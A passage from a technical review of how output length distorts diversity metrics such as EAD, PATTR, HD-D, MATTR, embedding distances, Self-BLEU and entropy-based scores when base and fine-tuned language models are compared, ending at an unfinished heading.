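AdaLab, the best-scoring system tested on a set of everyday dialogues, produced responses averaging 11.30 tokens and had a Distinct score of 3.96%. Its 5,800 test responses contain about 65,500 tokens, of which about 2,600 are different. A uniform source would produce about 26,960 different tokens at that length, so EAD is 2,600 / 26,960, or about 9.6%, which matches the published figure of 9.63%.

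Real word frequencies are far from the equal probabilities that EAD assumes and closer to Zipf's law. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on a weaker hypothesis, that the expected count for a uniform source grows roughly in proportion to the expected count for a real one. The hypothesis held for film subtitles, where EAD stayed stable as the sampled sentences got longer. For Twitter messages EAD fell with length, which Liu and colleagues think is because users pack as much as they can into a limited space. They advise researchers to plot EAD against length on the training data before relying on it. Their other test, on an artificial word distribution, is less informative than it looks because that distribution gives nearly every word the same probability and so already meets the assumption being tested.

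EAD does not usefully control for length when the pool is small. A uniform source over 30,522 words rarely repeats itself in a few hundred draws, so the expected number of distinct words is almost equal to the total number of words. For the Alice passage, the expected number is 164.6 and EAD is 0.608, against a type-token ratio of 0.606. For the Zipf source, EAD falls from 0.63 at 100 words to 0.34 at 1,000, almost exactly as the type-token ratio does. For a pool of sixteen 500-token outputs, or 8,000 tokens, the adjustment raises the score by about 14%.

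Liu and colleagues also compared EAD with human ratings. Crowdworkers scored 100 sets of 15 responses for each of ten dialogue systems, and the researchers correlated the average ratings with both automatic scores.

| Correlation with human ratings | Everyday dialogues, Distinct | Everyday dialogues, EAD | Film subtitles, Distinct | Film subtitles, EAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
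| Spearman (ranks) | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Kendall (ranks) | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.56 |

EAD does better in every row, but with only ten systems most of the gains are too small to mean much. The rating instructions also favoured EAD, because workers were told that new words are harder to add in a longer sentence and were asked to judge whether a set was diverse for its length. The ratings therefore support EAD as a measure of length-adjusted diversity, but they don't show that readers adjust for length on their own.

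### Penalising distance from a target length: PATTR

Deshpande, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025), in *A Penalty Goes a Long Way*, propose the penalty-adjusted type-token ratio (PATTR) for choosing diverse texts from a large synthetic collection. The researcher sets a target length L, such as 200 words for a short story, and adds the distance from the target to the denominator:

PATTR = V / (N + |N − L|)

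With a target of 200, the Alice passage scores 100 / (165 + 35) = 0.50.

For any text shorter than the target length L, PATTR's denominator is L, because N + (L − N) = L. The score therefore rises as the text gets longer and uses more different words. Above the target, the denominator grows by two for every extra word, so the score falls faster than the ordinary type-token ratio. For the Zipf source with a target of 400 words, PATTR is 0.16 at 100 words, 0.45 at 400 and 0.21 at 1,000. The source is the same at every length, so these differences mostly reflect how close each text is to 400 words.

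Deshpande and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments where seven instruction-tuned models wrote 12,000 video scripts each at T = 1. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rank correlation between PATTR and script length was −0.42 with a target of 100 words, +0.03 with a target of 275 and +0.91 with a target of 400. The median script had 285 words, so the correlation was close to zero only when the target was near the model's typical length.

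They also took groups of ten scripts and recorded how often the script with the highest diversity score came from the shortest quarter. If the score were unrelated to length, this would happen in roughly 25 to 30% of groups.

| Model | Compression ratio, first 128 words | MATTR, 32-word window | PATTR, target 200 | PATTR, target 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-13B | 67% | 38% | 29% | 0.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37% | 20% | 65% | 0.6% |
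| Phi-3-medium | 44% | 43% | 90% | 21% |

The paper interprets the low figures in the last column as robustness to length bias, but a figure of 0.6% is further from chance than most of the others and means that PATTR almost never picked a short script.

PATTR is useful for filtering for texts that are both varied and close to a set length. Deshpande and colleagues used each measure to select each model's top 10, 100 and 1,000 scripts, then compared how much the scripts in each selection overlapped, using four overlap scores and four limits on length. PATTR's selections overlapped less than those of both MATTR and the compression ratio in 14 of the 16 combinations for the top 10, 12 for the top 100 and 15 for the top 1,000. They did not test PATTR against human judgements.

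PATTR can show a difference between a base model and its aligned version where none exists. Suppose both models draw words from the same Zipf source, and their outputs have the average lengths observed on the controversial questions, 37 for Llama 2 and 412 for its Chat version. With a target length of 400, the base model scores 0.07 and the aligned model 0.43. The ordinary type-token ratio has the opposite bias and scores the base model higher.

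### Which corrections remove the length effect

Early validation studies favoured MTLD. McCarthy and Jarvis (2010) compared it with vocd-D, HD-D, the type-token ratio, Maas and Yule's K, a score based on how often words repeat. MTLD was the only index they did not find to vary with length across two collections of text. They still advised researchers to report MTLD, Maas and either vocd-D or HD-D together, because each seemed to capture something the others missed.

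Fergadiotis, Wright and Green (2015), in *Psychometric Evaluation of Lexical Diversity Indices*, recorded 442 adults without neurological conditions doing four speaking tasks, such as retelling a story. They used a statistical model to separate the variation shared by four indices, which should reflect the speaker's lexical diversity, from influences specific to one index. MATTR and MTLD were the stronger indicators of lexical diversity, while D and Maas showed signs of also measuring something else.

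Bestgen disputes parallel sampling, the usual test for length effects. A researcher cuts every text to, say, 300 words, scores it whole, and then scores its halves, thirds and quarters. If the average score changes, the researcher concludes that the index depends on length. But cutting a text separates its repetitions. A word that occurs once in the introduction and once in the conclusion repeats in the whole text but not in either half, so HD-D ought to change. Bestgen argues that this flaw is the main reason earlier studies found that HD-D depends on length.

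The usual statistical test can also mislead. It compares the average score at each length, so an index passes if some texts' scores rise and others fall by the same amount. With parallel sampling, MATTR's averages on one set of essays ranged from 0.774 to 0.775, with no significant difference, although many individual texts' scores changed greatly. When Bestgen shuffled the words of each text and scored the first 60, 80, 120 and 240, individual scores hardly changed, yet the averages differed significantly.

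Bestgen therefore used the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between texts. A value of 1 means length makes no difference. He tested ten indices on 188 essays cut to 240 words and 223 essays cut to 400, using four methods of producing shorter versions. One method splits a text into groups of two, three or four consecutive words and takes one word at random from each group, which keeps the sample spread over the whole text.

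The type-token ratio and its three rescaled forms did very badly. HD-D, MATTR, MTLD and two other averages over segments nearly always had mean values above 0.90. HD-D had a value of at least 0.9993 in six of the eight tests, and its lower values came from parallel sampling. The shuffling test was bound to favour HD-D, because shuffling a text and taking its first words is the same operation that HD-D averages over. The test that takes one word from each group is better evidence, and HD-D did very well there too. A further set of 130 spoken monologues led to the same conclusions.

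All of these tests used human language, and Bestgen's shortened texts were not originally written to those lengths. A model that writes 100 words when asked for a summary and 400 when asked for an essay may choose different words for reasons unrelated to the effect of text length on the index. Bestgen suggests asking learners to write complete essays of several lengths on one topic. The same experiment would be easy to run on language models.

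### The twofold length problem

Bestgen's second objection applies even to the indices that pass. HD-D, MATTR and MTLD remove the effect of text length by introducing another length, which the researcher chooses, and that choice can change which of two texts ranks as more diverse. Bestgen calls the two difficulties together the twofold length problem.

Two invented 300-word texts show how this happens. Text X uses three words 50 times each and 150 other words once each. Text Y uses 100 words three times each.

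| Sample size n | HD-D, Text X | HD-D, Text Y | Ranked more diverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 0.57 | 0.87 | Y |
| 100 | 0.53 | 0.71 | Y |
| 200 | 0.52 | 0.48 | X |

Text X has more distinct words, 153 against 100, but three words make up half of it. A small sample mostly reflects the common words, so Text X looks repetitive. A large sample also picks up many of the rare words, so Text X looks more diverse. Ecologists described the same reversal for species counts in the 1970s, and neither ranking is an error. The window in MATTR plays a similar role to sample size, because it sets how far apart two uses of a word can be and still count as repetition. The threshold in MTLD sets this distance indirectly, because a lower threshold takes more words to reach.

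When Bestgen varied the parameter values on the two essay collections, the ranking of texts changed for every index. The best intraclass correlations were barely above 0.90, and HD-D was the least affected. The practical effect in his data was modest. In the shorter essays, the correlation between HD-D and graders' quality marks ranged from 0.285 with n = 24 to 0.342 with n = 216, a difference that was not statistically significant. For MTLD in the same essays, the correlation ranged from 0.242 to 0.320, and the difference was significant.

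Bestgen recommends HD-D for measuring the diversity of a whole text, and MATTR or MTLD for local repetition. For HD-D, he suggests trying several sample sizes (n) and checking that the conclusion holds. A researcher who thinks rare words matter as much as common ones should set n to the length of the shortest text, while n = 42 makes comparison with older work easier. Even 42 can be too large for language model outputs, because HD-D needs at least n words and base models sometimes stop sooner. Dropping the short outputs would make HD-D computable but would bias the sample of base model outputs.

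### Copies and different outputs

Differences in sampling settings can distort a comparison even when the index corrects for length. *Beware of Words* (2024) found that both MATTR and MTLD rose significantly with temperature in texts by ChatGPT. They also rose with the frequency penalty, a setting that makes a token less likely each time the model uses it.

The indices also describe only part of what linguists mean by lexical diversity. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025) treats the balance of variety and repetition as one of seven dimensions. Another is text length, so correcting for length removes something that some linguists would count as diversity.

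For per-prompt diversity, the larger limitation is that these indices measure how much words repeat within one text or one pool and don't compare outputs with each other. "The nurse thanked the doctor" and "The doctor thanked the nurse" describe different events but contain the same words equally often. HD-D, like any score computed from word counts, gives this pair the same score as two copies of either sentence.

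Averaging the ratios of separate outputs misses copying between them, and joining the outputs before computing HD-D or MATTR barely exposes it. Two joined copies of the Alice passage have a type-token ratio of 0.303, half that of a single copy, but HD-D falls only from 0.828 to 0.784. Sixteen copies would have an HD-D of about 0.75, and no number of copies would bring it below 0.746, because a sample of 42 words from so large a pool rarely contains the same word from two copies. MATTR changes even less, because 232 of the 281 windows in two joined copies lie entirely within one copy and give the same ratios as before.

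## How length affects embedding and entropy scores

Indices built from word counts don't detect copying between outputs, so researchers also use scores that compare outputs directly or are computed from the model's probabilities. Longer outputs also change these scores, raising some and lowering others.

| Score | As outputs get longer, the score | Measured diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Divergent Semantic Integration | rises, then levels off | higher, then unchanged |
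| Mean pairwise distance between embeddings | tends to fall | lower |
| Self-BLEU | tends to rise | lower |
| Edit distance divided by length | can rise or fall | higher or lower |
| Total entropy | rises | higher |
| Branching factor | often falls | lower |

### Distances between the words of one text

Divergent Semantic Integration (DSI) measures how far apart the ideas in a single text are. Johnson, Kaufman and colleagues (2022), in *Divergent semantic integration (DSI)*, developed it to predict how creative human readers would find a short story. The software takes word vectors from BERT, which represents each word in the context of its sentence, and averages the cosine distance over all pairs of the m vectors:

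DSI = [2 / (m(m − 1))] Σᵢ<ⱼ [1 − cos(wᵢ, wⱼ)]

To test for a length effect, Johnson and colleagues cut stories to a fixed length, drew random groups of words from them until they had used every word, and averaged the scores of the groups. With 90-word stories, the average DSI was 0.80 for groups of 10 words, 0.82 for 18, 0.83 for 30 and 45, and 0.84 for the whole story. With 200-word stories, it rose from 0.81 to 0.85 and levelled off at groups of about 50 words. With 2,000-word texts, it levelled off at about 200. In both sets of stories, the rise of 0.04 was about four times the standard deviation between stories, which was about 0.01.

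Most of this rise may come from how the software pairs word vectors. It takes two vectors for each word, from neighbouring layers of BERT, and pairs every vector with every other. A text of n words therefore has n(2n − 1) pairs, n of which match a word with itself. If those n pairs have a distance near zero and all others average 0.84, DSI comes to 0.80, 0.82, 0.83, 0.83 and 0.84 at the five lengths tested on the 90-word stories, matching the published averages. Using 0.85 instead reproduces four of the five averages for the 200-word stories.

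A very short base-model output would therefore score slightly too low on DSI and too high on type-token ratio. DSI is stable for long outputs but may be less informative. Its correlation with human creativity ratings was 0.77 for one set of stories averaging 60 words, and 0.35 and 0.09 for two sets averaging 443 and 476 words. Johnson and colleagues suggest that raters of longer stories also respond to things like character development. The sets also differed in their prompts and raters, so the cause of the lower correlations is uncertain.

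### Averaging a long output into one vector

Mean pairwise distance and the Vendi score usually need one vector per output. Many encoders produce it by averaging the vectors of all the output's tokens, which is called mean pooling. Cheng and colleagues warn that this can make long outputs look less diverse than they are.

A simple model shows how. Suppose each token's vector is the sum of three unrelated parts: one that all outputs to the prompt share (the topic), one specific to the output (its idea), and one that varies from token to token. If a, d and b are the average squared lengths of these parts, then for two outputs of n tokens each:

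cosine similarity ≈ a / (a + d + b/n)

Averaging shrinks the token-to-token part as the output length n grows and leaves the other two unchanged. With a = 1, d = 0.25 and b = 20, the distance between two outputs is 0.56 at 20 tokens, 0.31 at 100 and 0.23 at 400, although their ideas differ by the same amount. The distance approaches 0.20, the part due to ideas alone. Short outputs therefore look more diverse than their ideas are, which favours a base model that writes less than its aligned version. The effect should be weaker in practice, because real encoders use context and the vectors of neighbouring tokens are not independent.

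Cheng and colleagues also found that longer generated texts generally had lower mean pairwise distances after they adjusted for task, prompt and entropy per token, though the relationship was not linear.

### Input limits of sentence encoders

Encoders also have a maximum input length, and software often discards anything beyond it without warning. The model cards of two common sentence encoders, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and all-mpnet-base-v2, give default limits of 256 and 384 word pieces, or roughly 190 and 290 English words. The first would drop about half of a 400-word answer and the second more than a quarter, while a 40-word answer would fit into either.

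When an embedding model cuts off text beyond its input limit, the diversity score compares the openings of long outputs with the whole of short ones. If openings are more alike than endings, this makes the model that writes longer outputs look less diverse. In *Diverse, not Short*, Deshpande and colleagues sampled 10,000 stories from each of two aligned models and found that grammatical patterns often repeated across prompts at the start of the story. The limit can also hide similarities when two answers begin differently but reach the same conclusion. A researcher can check for truncation by counting how many outputs from each model exceed the limit.

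### Self-BLEU and edit distance

Self-BLEU tends to rise with length because longer outputs give a word sequence more places to match. If the source again draws evenly from 1,000 words, two 100-word outputs share 9.5% of their words, meaning that 9.5% of the words in one also occur in the other. At 400 words each, the share is 33%. With fifteen other outputs as references, the share is 78% at 100 words and nearly 100% at 400. BLEU multiplies the match rates for sequences of one to four words, so a single zero makes the whole score zero unless the software adjusts for it. Short outputs often share no four-word sequence, so without that adjustment they score zero, which would indicate perfect diversity.

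BLEU's brevity penalty multiplies the score of an output shorter than its reference by exp(1 − r/c), where c is the output's length in words and r is the reference's. The factor is 0.37 for a 50-word output and a 100-word reference. If the software scores each pair of outputs separately, the penalty lowers Self-BLEU for a model whose outputs vary in length, which makes the model look more diverse. The penalty matters less when all the other outputs serve as references together, because BLEU then uses the reference closest in length.

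Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. The raw count grows with length, so researchers often divide it by the length of the longer text:

normalised edit distance = edits(a, b) / max(length of a, length of b)

Dividing the word-level edit distance by the length of the longer answer keeps the score between 0 and 1 but does not remove the effect of length. Suppose two answers begin with the same ten words and have nothing else in common. Their normalised distance is 0.5 if both have 20 words and 0.95 if both have 200, so a stock opening barely lowers the score of longer outputs. Differences in length also count as diversity. If a 100-word answer is identical to the first 100 words of a 400-word answer, turning it into the longer one takes 300 insertions, so the distance is 0.75.

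### Total entropy and entropy per token

The total entropy of an output adds up the uncertainty at every step:

H(Y | x) = E[Σₜ Hₜ]

Total entropy is the sum of the next-token distribution's entropy at each step, averaged over outputs. A model that always chooses among four equally likely tokens has an entropy of 1.39 nats per step, which adds up to 139 over 100 tokens and 555 over 400. A model can therefore have higher total entropy because it writes more.

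The branching factor divides by length to remove this effect, but this works fully only if Hₜ stays constant throughout the output. Yang and colleagues measured the branching factor over every five tokens and found that it usually fell over the course of the output. By swapping the preceding text, they traced the decline largely to the model conditioning on its own earlier output, which happened regardless of task. Unexpected text temporarily raised the branching factor again.

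Suppose a model's entropy is 2 nats per token for the first 50 tokens and 1 nat per token after that. A 50-token output has a branching factor of exp(2) = 7.4. A 400-token output has an average entropy of (100 + 350) / 400 = 1.125 nats per token and a branching factor of 3.1, so the same model seems less than half as diverse when it writes more.

Output length also determines which estimator Yang and colleagues use. For outputs below a threshold length, they calculate the entropy at each step. For longer ones, they use the negative log-probability of the tokens the model sampled, which needs less computation. They show that the two averages converge as outputs get longer, but a model with short outputs and one with long outputs may still be scored with different estimators.

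### Two ways to average over outputs of unequal length

When outputs differ in length, a researcher can average per output or per token. Cheng and colleagues contrast the branching factor with a measure they call generation perplexity. If output i has length Lᵢ and the entropies of its steps add up to Sᵢ, the two estimates are:

branching factor = exp(average of Sᵢ / Lᵢ over all outputs)

generation perplexity = exp(Σᵢ Sᵢ / Σᵢ Lᵢ)

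The branching factor weights every output equally, while generation perplexity weights every token equally. Generation perplexity differs from ordinary perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts an existing text.

Cheng and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that writes short essays half the time and long essays the other half. Short essays have two words, each drawn uniformly from 100 options, so their entropy is log 100 = 4.61 per word. Long essays have ten words, each drawn uniformly from two options, so their entropy is log 2 = 0.69 per word.

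branching factor = exp[(4.61 + 0.69) / 2] ≈ 14

generation perplexity = exp[(0.69 + ½ × 2 × 4.61 + ½ × 10 × 0.69) / 6] ≈ 4.3

The 0.69 at the start of the second calculation is the uncertainty about which length the model will choose, and 6 is the average length. Without the length term, generation perplexity would be 3.8, so most of the gap comes from the weighting. A second model that always writes ten words, each chosen with equal probability from eight, scores 8 on both measures. The two-essay model is more diverse than the second model by branching factor but less diverse by generation perplexity.

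Cheng and colleagues recommend the branching factor for stories, which people judge as whole outputs, and generation perplexity for tasks such as multiple-choice questions. Published branching factors may not be comparable with one another. Yang and colleagues compute one for each prompt and average the results. Cheng and colleagues average the entropies over all prompts before taking the exponential, which gives a lower number than Yang and colleagues' method whenever entropy differs between prompts.

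### Canopy Entropy

The measure that Cheng and colleagues put at the centre of their study is total entropy with the stopping decision included. They call it Canopy Entropy, after a picture of generation as a tree in which every complete output is a leaf. At each step the model chooses among all tokens and the stop signal, so the step entropies add up to the joint uncertainty about length and content introduced earlier:

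Canopy Entropy = E[Σₜ Hₜ] = H(L, Y | X)

Here X is the prompt, and the average runs over prompts as well as outputs. The proof treats a finished output as if it were followed by an endless run of stop signals. These extra steps have no uncertainty, so they add nothing to the total. The result then follows from the chain rule for entropy. The exponential of Canopy Entropy is the effective number of complete outputs.

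Cheng and colleagues estimate entropy by sampling outputs for each prompt, adding up the step entropies of each output and averaging the sums. They stop every output at 4,000 tokens, which can only lower the estimate because any uncertainty after that point is lost. In their main experiments, fewer than 1% of outputs hit the cap in most groups, and 4.3% did in the worst group. The worst groups all came from base models, so the cap understates base models' entropy slightly more than aligned models'. Sampling more outputs per prompt reduces only part of the random error, because the rest comes from differences between prompts.

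In one study, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B each produced 100 outputs for each of 100 prompts per task. The tasks were maths problems, coding, sentence completion and story writing, and sampling was at T = 1 from the 100 most likely tokens. The branching factor and generation perplexity fell after fine-tuning in all twelve model-task pairs. Canopy Entropy fell in ten, and both exceptions were in story writing.

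| Story writing | Canopy Entropy | Generation perplexity | Average length implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, base | 445 | 3.57 | 350 |
| Qwen3-8B, aligned | 454 | 2.28 | 550 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 1,320 | 7.40 | 660 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, aligned | 471 | 2.93 | 440 |
| Gemma-3-12B, base | 692 | 7.98 | 330 |
| Gemma-3-12B, aligned | 892 | 2.22 | 1,120 |

The last column follows from the other two, because average length in tokens equals Canopy Entropy divided by the logarithm of generation perplexity. Gemma's Canopy Entropy rose by 29% because its outputs became more than three times as long, even though its uncertainty per token fell steeply. Qwen's rose by 2%, which was less than the standard error.

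Even Gemma's increase shrank to 4%, with a standard error of 7 percentage points, when Cheng and colleagues raised the sampling limit from 100 to 5,000 tokens. The lower limit had hidden more uncertainty in the base models than in the aligned ones. On sentence completion, the higher limit increased base Qwen's Canopy Entropy from 826 to 1,926, but aligned Qwen's only from 112 to 114.

Prompting also affects the length of base model outputs. Base models often treated an instruction as unfinished text and added a short fragment, and some coding prompts produced no output until the researchers removed a closing delimiter. When each prompt included five worked examples, base models often continued with more questions and answers. Canopy Entropy then fell after fine-tuning in all twelve comparisons, but the base outputs were now very long. Judging from the published scores, Gemma's base outputs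 averaged about 2,700 tokens on coding, so many may have reached the 4,000-token cap. In both setups, the length of a base output does not reliably show how long the model's answer is.

### Whether longer outputs carry more entropy per token

Cheng and colleagues then asked whether longer outputs to the same prompt have higher or lower entropy per token than shorter ones. For each prompt, they computed the correlation between length and entropy per token across the 100 outputs, then combined the results over prompts. The table gives the correlation before and after fine-tuning.

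| Task | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | −0.02 → 0.09 | −0.27 → 0.38 | −0.13 → 0.23 |
| Coding | −0.41 → 0.61 | −0.38 → 0.26 | −0.27 → 0.40 |
| Sentence completion | 0.06 → 0.52 | −0.26 → −0.29 | −0.23 → 0.15 |
| Stories | −0.27 → 0.16 | −0.24 → −0.13 | −0.17 → −0.02 |

The correlation between length and score was higher for the fine-tuned model than for the base model in eleven of the twelve comparisons. Cheng and colleagues conclude that longer outputs from base models become redundant, while those from fine-tuned models stay informative. The correlation also rose in eleven comparisons with the 5,000-token limit and in nine with five examples in the prompt. The evidence about base models is weaker, because five of their twelve correlations were positive with the 5,000-token limit, instead of one. For Llama's stories, for example, the base correlation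 went from −0.24 to 0.20.

"Informative" also has a narrow meaning here. Entropy per token measures how uncertain the model was about its next token, and incoherent text can have high entropy. A positive correlation could also arise because a model writes more when it is uncertain how to answer. Cheng and colleagues say that their analysis is descriptive and that entropy does not directly capture factual accuracy or human judgements of quality.

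### How entropy per token relates to differences in meaning

The study's best-known result is that the link between entropy and semantic diversity nearly triples. Cheng and colleagues measured semantic diversity as the mean pairwise distance between the embeddings of the 100 outputs to a prompt. They fitted a regression to all 2,400 combinations of prompt, model family and version to predict this distance from entropy per token. The regression adjusts for task, prompt, model family and length, and lets the effects of entropy and length differ between base and fine-tuned models.

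The slope for entropy per token was 0.688 for base models and 2.011 for fine-tuned ones, on a log-odds scale. If the average distance is 0.25, raising entropy by a quarter of a standard deviation would increase the distance to about 0.28 for a base model and 0.36 for a fine-tuned one. The slope stayed steeper for fine-tuned models in every check. The ratio of the fine-tuned slope to the base slope was 1.7 when a language model judged which answers meant the same thing, 2.8 with a rescaled Vendi score, 4.6 with a different encoder and 5.2 with five examples in the prompt.

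At equal length and average entropy, the regression predicts lower semantic diversity for fine-tuned models than for base models, even though diversity rises more steeply with entropy in fine-tuned models. Their entropy was usually below that average, judging by the published branching factors, which put eleven of the twelve fine-tuned groups below the middle of the pooled range. The steeper slope widens the gap there, because diversity falls faster as entropy drops.

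Part of the difference in slopes may arise because the relationship between entropy and embedding distance is curved. When entropy is near zero, all outputs to a prompt are nearly identical, so a little more entropy can separate them quickly. Once outputs express different ideas, further entropy adds little distance because they still share a topic. If the same curve described every model, fine-tuned models would show a steeper slope because they sit on its low-entropy, steeper part. The regression fits one slope to each group, so it cannot easily distinguish this explanation from fine-tuned models producing more distance at the same entropy.

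## Holding output length constant in a comparison

Cheng and colleagues used a regression to adjust for length after the models had generated their outputs. Researchers can also make the lengths equal by cutting outputs, asking for a certain length or comparing only outputs of similar length. Each method loses some information, and a comparison at equal lengths measures something different from one at natural lengths.

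### Why the two comparisons can disagree

Suppose a writer asks a base model and its aligned version for story ideas and reads five answers from each. The base model writes 50 words per answer, enough for one idea, which it picks uniformly at random from a pool of 20. The aligned version writes 200 words per answer, with four different ideas picked the same way from a pool of 8. If each answer contains k different ideas from a pool of m, the expected number of different ideas in five answers is m × [1 − (1 − k/m)⁵].

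| Length of each answer | Base model | Aligned model | More ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural (50 and 200 words) | 4.5 | 7.8 | Aligned |
| Both 50 words | 4.5 | 3.9 | Base |
| Both 200 words | 13.4 | 7.8 | Base |

At natural lengths, the aligned model gives the writer more ideas. At either common length, the base model gives more because it draws on a wider pool. Comparing at natural lengths measures how much variety a user receives, and using equal lengths shows whether training narrowed the model's range of ideas, apart from its effect on length.

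The last row assumes that the base model would keep adding ideas if its answers were longer. Real base models often stop early or drift into a new question, so there may be no 200-word answers to test that assumption on.

Output length needs controlling only if it affects the scores of the models being compared. Karouzos and colleagues argue that length does not systematically predict embedding diversity, but their data compare tasks, with each figure averaged over all 13 versions of the model. Across their 15 tasks, the rank correlation between average length and mean pairwise distance is only about 0.15. Answers to grade-school maths problems averaged 137 words and a distance of 0.128, while answers to a set of factual questions averaged 142 words and a distance of 0.262. Two versions of the model could still differ in score because one writes more than the other on the same task.

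### Cutting outputs and scoring blocks of fixed size

Cutting outputs to the same length works on text that already exists and doesn't depend on the model following a length instruction. In the news-summary test, it narrowed the gap between the most and least repetitive models. Its main drawback is that the score then covers only the openings of the outputs.

Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023), in *RLCD*, compared diversity using at most the first 20 words of each response, which leaves out any variation later in longer responses. RLCD is a post-training method that prompts a model for a good and a bad response to the same request and trains on the contrast. The researchers took 10,000 words of output from each model and counted distinct word sequences. On requests for help, 30.2% of the RLCD model's words were distinct, against 26.2% for the base model, LLaMA-7B. On prompts that invite harmful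 replies, the figures were 11.0% for the RLCD model and 22.9% for the base model. The researchers attribute the RLCD model's low score to repetitive refusals.

The RLCD model's helpful responses averaged 118 tokens, or roughly 90 words, so the score ignored more than three-quarters of a typical response. It counted a stock refusal at the start but not any varied text after it. Scoring only the start of a story causes a similar problem. In *Diverse, not Short*, Deshpande and colleagues found that the most repeated grammatical pattern, found in openings such as "In a" or "As the", appeared in 15,782 of 20,000 stories. About 23% of its occurrences came at the very beginning, compared with about 1% if they were spread evenly over a 100-word story.

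A limit on new tokens also truncates outputs, but only from models that don't stop before reaching it. Yang, Klein and colleagues capped responses at 300 tokens, and the base model's story outlines often reached the cap because of bad formatting.

Even when researchers score the same number of words from each model, the result can depend on the number they choose. *Richness Is Not Evenness* (2026) studies models trained repeatedly on their own output. In one experiment, which sampled without nucleus truncation, the share of distinct words in the full texts of 70,000 to 77,000 words fell by 44% over nine rounds of training, while the number of distinct words in blocks of 13,000 words fell by 29%. The full texts differ too little in length to explain the gap. A larger block probably shows a bigger loss because it contains more of the rare words that the model stops using.

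Blocks with equal word counts can also contain different numbers of outputs. A 10,000-word block takes 500 responses of 20 words each, but a model that often writes shorter responses needs more of them. If the responses answer different prompts, the extra responses add topics and therefore new words.

### Asking for a length in the prompt

Asking a model for a certain length produces complete outputs instead of fragments. In *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025) tested whether a model writes more varied text when the prompt tells it to answer as a particular person. They used 100 creative-writing prompts with human answers. In one condition they told the model to answer in "x words or less", where x was the length of the human answer rounded up to the nearest ten.

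The table gives n-gram diversity over the 100 responses, where higher means more diverse. The human answers scored 3.03.

| Model | Prompt | No length limit | Length limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | no persona | 2.87 | 3.08 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | detailed persona | 2.84 | 3.08 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | no persona | 3.15 | 3.32 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | detailed persona | 3.26 | 3.38 |

Llama's responses scored as less diverse than the human answers without the length limit and more diverse with it. The limit also changed the scores more than the persona did, although the study was about the persona. Not every score reversed. For example, Llama's compression ratio without a persona improved from 2.77 to 2.57 with the limit but was still worse than the human ratio of 2.51.

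Part of the gain is the length effect, since shorter responses make a smaller pool of words. Part may be a real change in the writing, because a model told to be brief may drop its preamble and closing summary. Kambhatla and colleagues' design cannot separate the two. Cutting the responses written without a length limit to the same lengths would help, because any remaining difference would come from what the model wrote. The wording "or less" also sets only a maximum, so a model can still write less than the human did.

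Both models in the table are instruction-tuned. Base models pose a larger obstacle because they do not reliably follow instructions, so a length request would control the length of the aligned model's outputs and leave the base model's largely unchanged.

*SlopBench* (2026), a benchmark of repetitive AI writing, gave models length bands for an email-writing task. The median upper limit was 110 words, close to the length of the human emails, which had a median of 90 words and a mean of 120. On MTLD, which is based on how long a text runs before it repeats, the human emails scored 101.5 and the models scored between 107.3 and 149.8. The models also scored higher in every other domain, most clearly where the human texts were shortest, and *SlopBench* warns that length may explain some of those gaps. The email gap is harder to explain by length. However, MTLD reveals little about repetition between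 outputs. Mistral Large, for example, ranked in the middle on MTLD but often reused the same openings.

Rewording a prompt can change response length even if the prompt doesn't mention length. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded their prompts in five ways to raise diversity, the median response length ranged from 0.74 to 3.01 times the original, and the average distance between responses rose under all five. They argue that length cannot explain the increase, because the wording with the largest gain made responses about 26% shorter and because gains tended to be smaller where responses grew longer. But short texts tend to look further apart in embedding space, so a length effect would produce the same pattern. The wording that tripled the length is better evidence for their claim, because it also raised the average distance.

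### Pairing outputs of similar length

Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of responses, so researchers can control length when they choose the pairs. *Diverse, not Short* tests this with short stories by aligned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-2-7B. Deshpande and colleagues asked each model to write a five-sentence story containing three given words, then to rewrite it with a new plot, new characters, a different kind of opening and exactly the same number of words. This gave 200,000 pairs per model. The rewrites were only 0.68 words shorter on average, but the standard deviation of the difference was 11 words, so the two stories in a pair often differed in length.

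They trained the model to prefer the rewrite, but only in pairs that met four conditions:

- The quality of the rewrite was at least the median for first drafts.
- Its quality was higher than that of its own first draft.
- Its entropy, the measure of diversity, was higher than that of the first draft.
- The two word counts differed by no more than five.

Quality scores came from ArmoRM, a model trained to predict human preferences. ArmoRM includes a step to remove the correlation between score and length, but on these stories both its scores and entropy correlated negatively with word count. Selecting for either one therefore favours short stories. Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO), the method used for comparison, selects for both by pairing the highest-entropy story from the best quarter by quality with the lowest-entropy story from the worst quarter. As a result, its preferred stories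 were about 50 words shorter than the rejected ones. The five-word rule cut this gap to about one word.

In the smallest case, only slightly more than 3,000 of the 200,000 pairs met all four matching conditions, and pairs selected this strictly may not be typical of what the model writes. A version that needs less compute replaced entropy with the type-token ratio and ArmoRM with the Maas index. These substitutes correlated only weakly with the originals, at 0.20 and 0.24, but the models trained with them did almost as well.

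The trained model's outputs changed in length even though the training pairs were matched. The table gives average story lengths in words. Olmo-2-13B was trained on the 7B model's pairs.

| Model | Before training | After DivPO | After matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 123 | 111 | 139 |
| Olmo-2-7B | 74 | 62 | 84 |
| Olmo-2-13B | 86 | 72 | 101 |

Deshpande and colleagues suspect that long stories were over-represented among the 3,000 pairs. The evaluation therefore still needed its own control for length.

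### Ranking a story against others of its length

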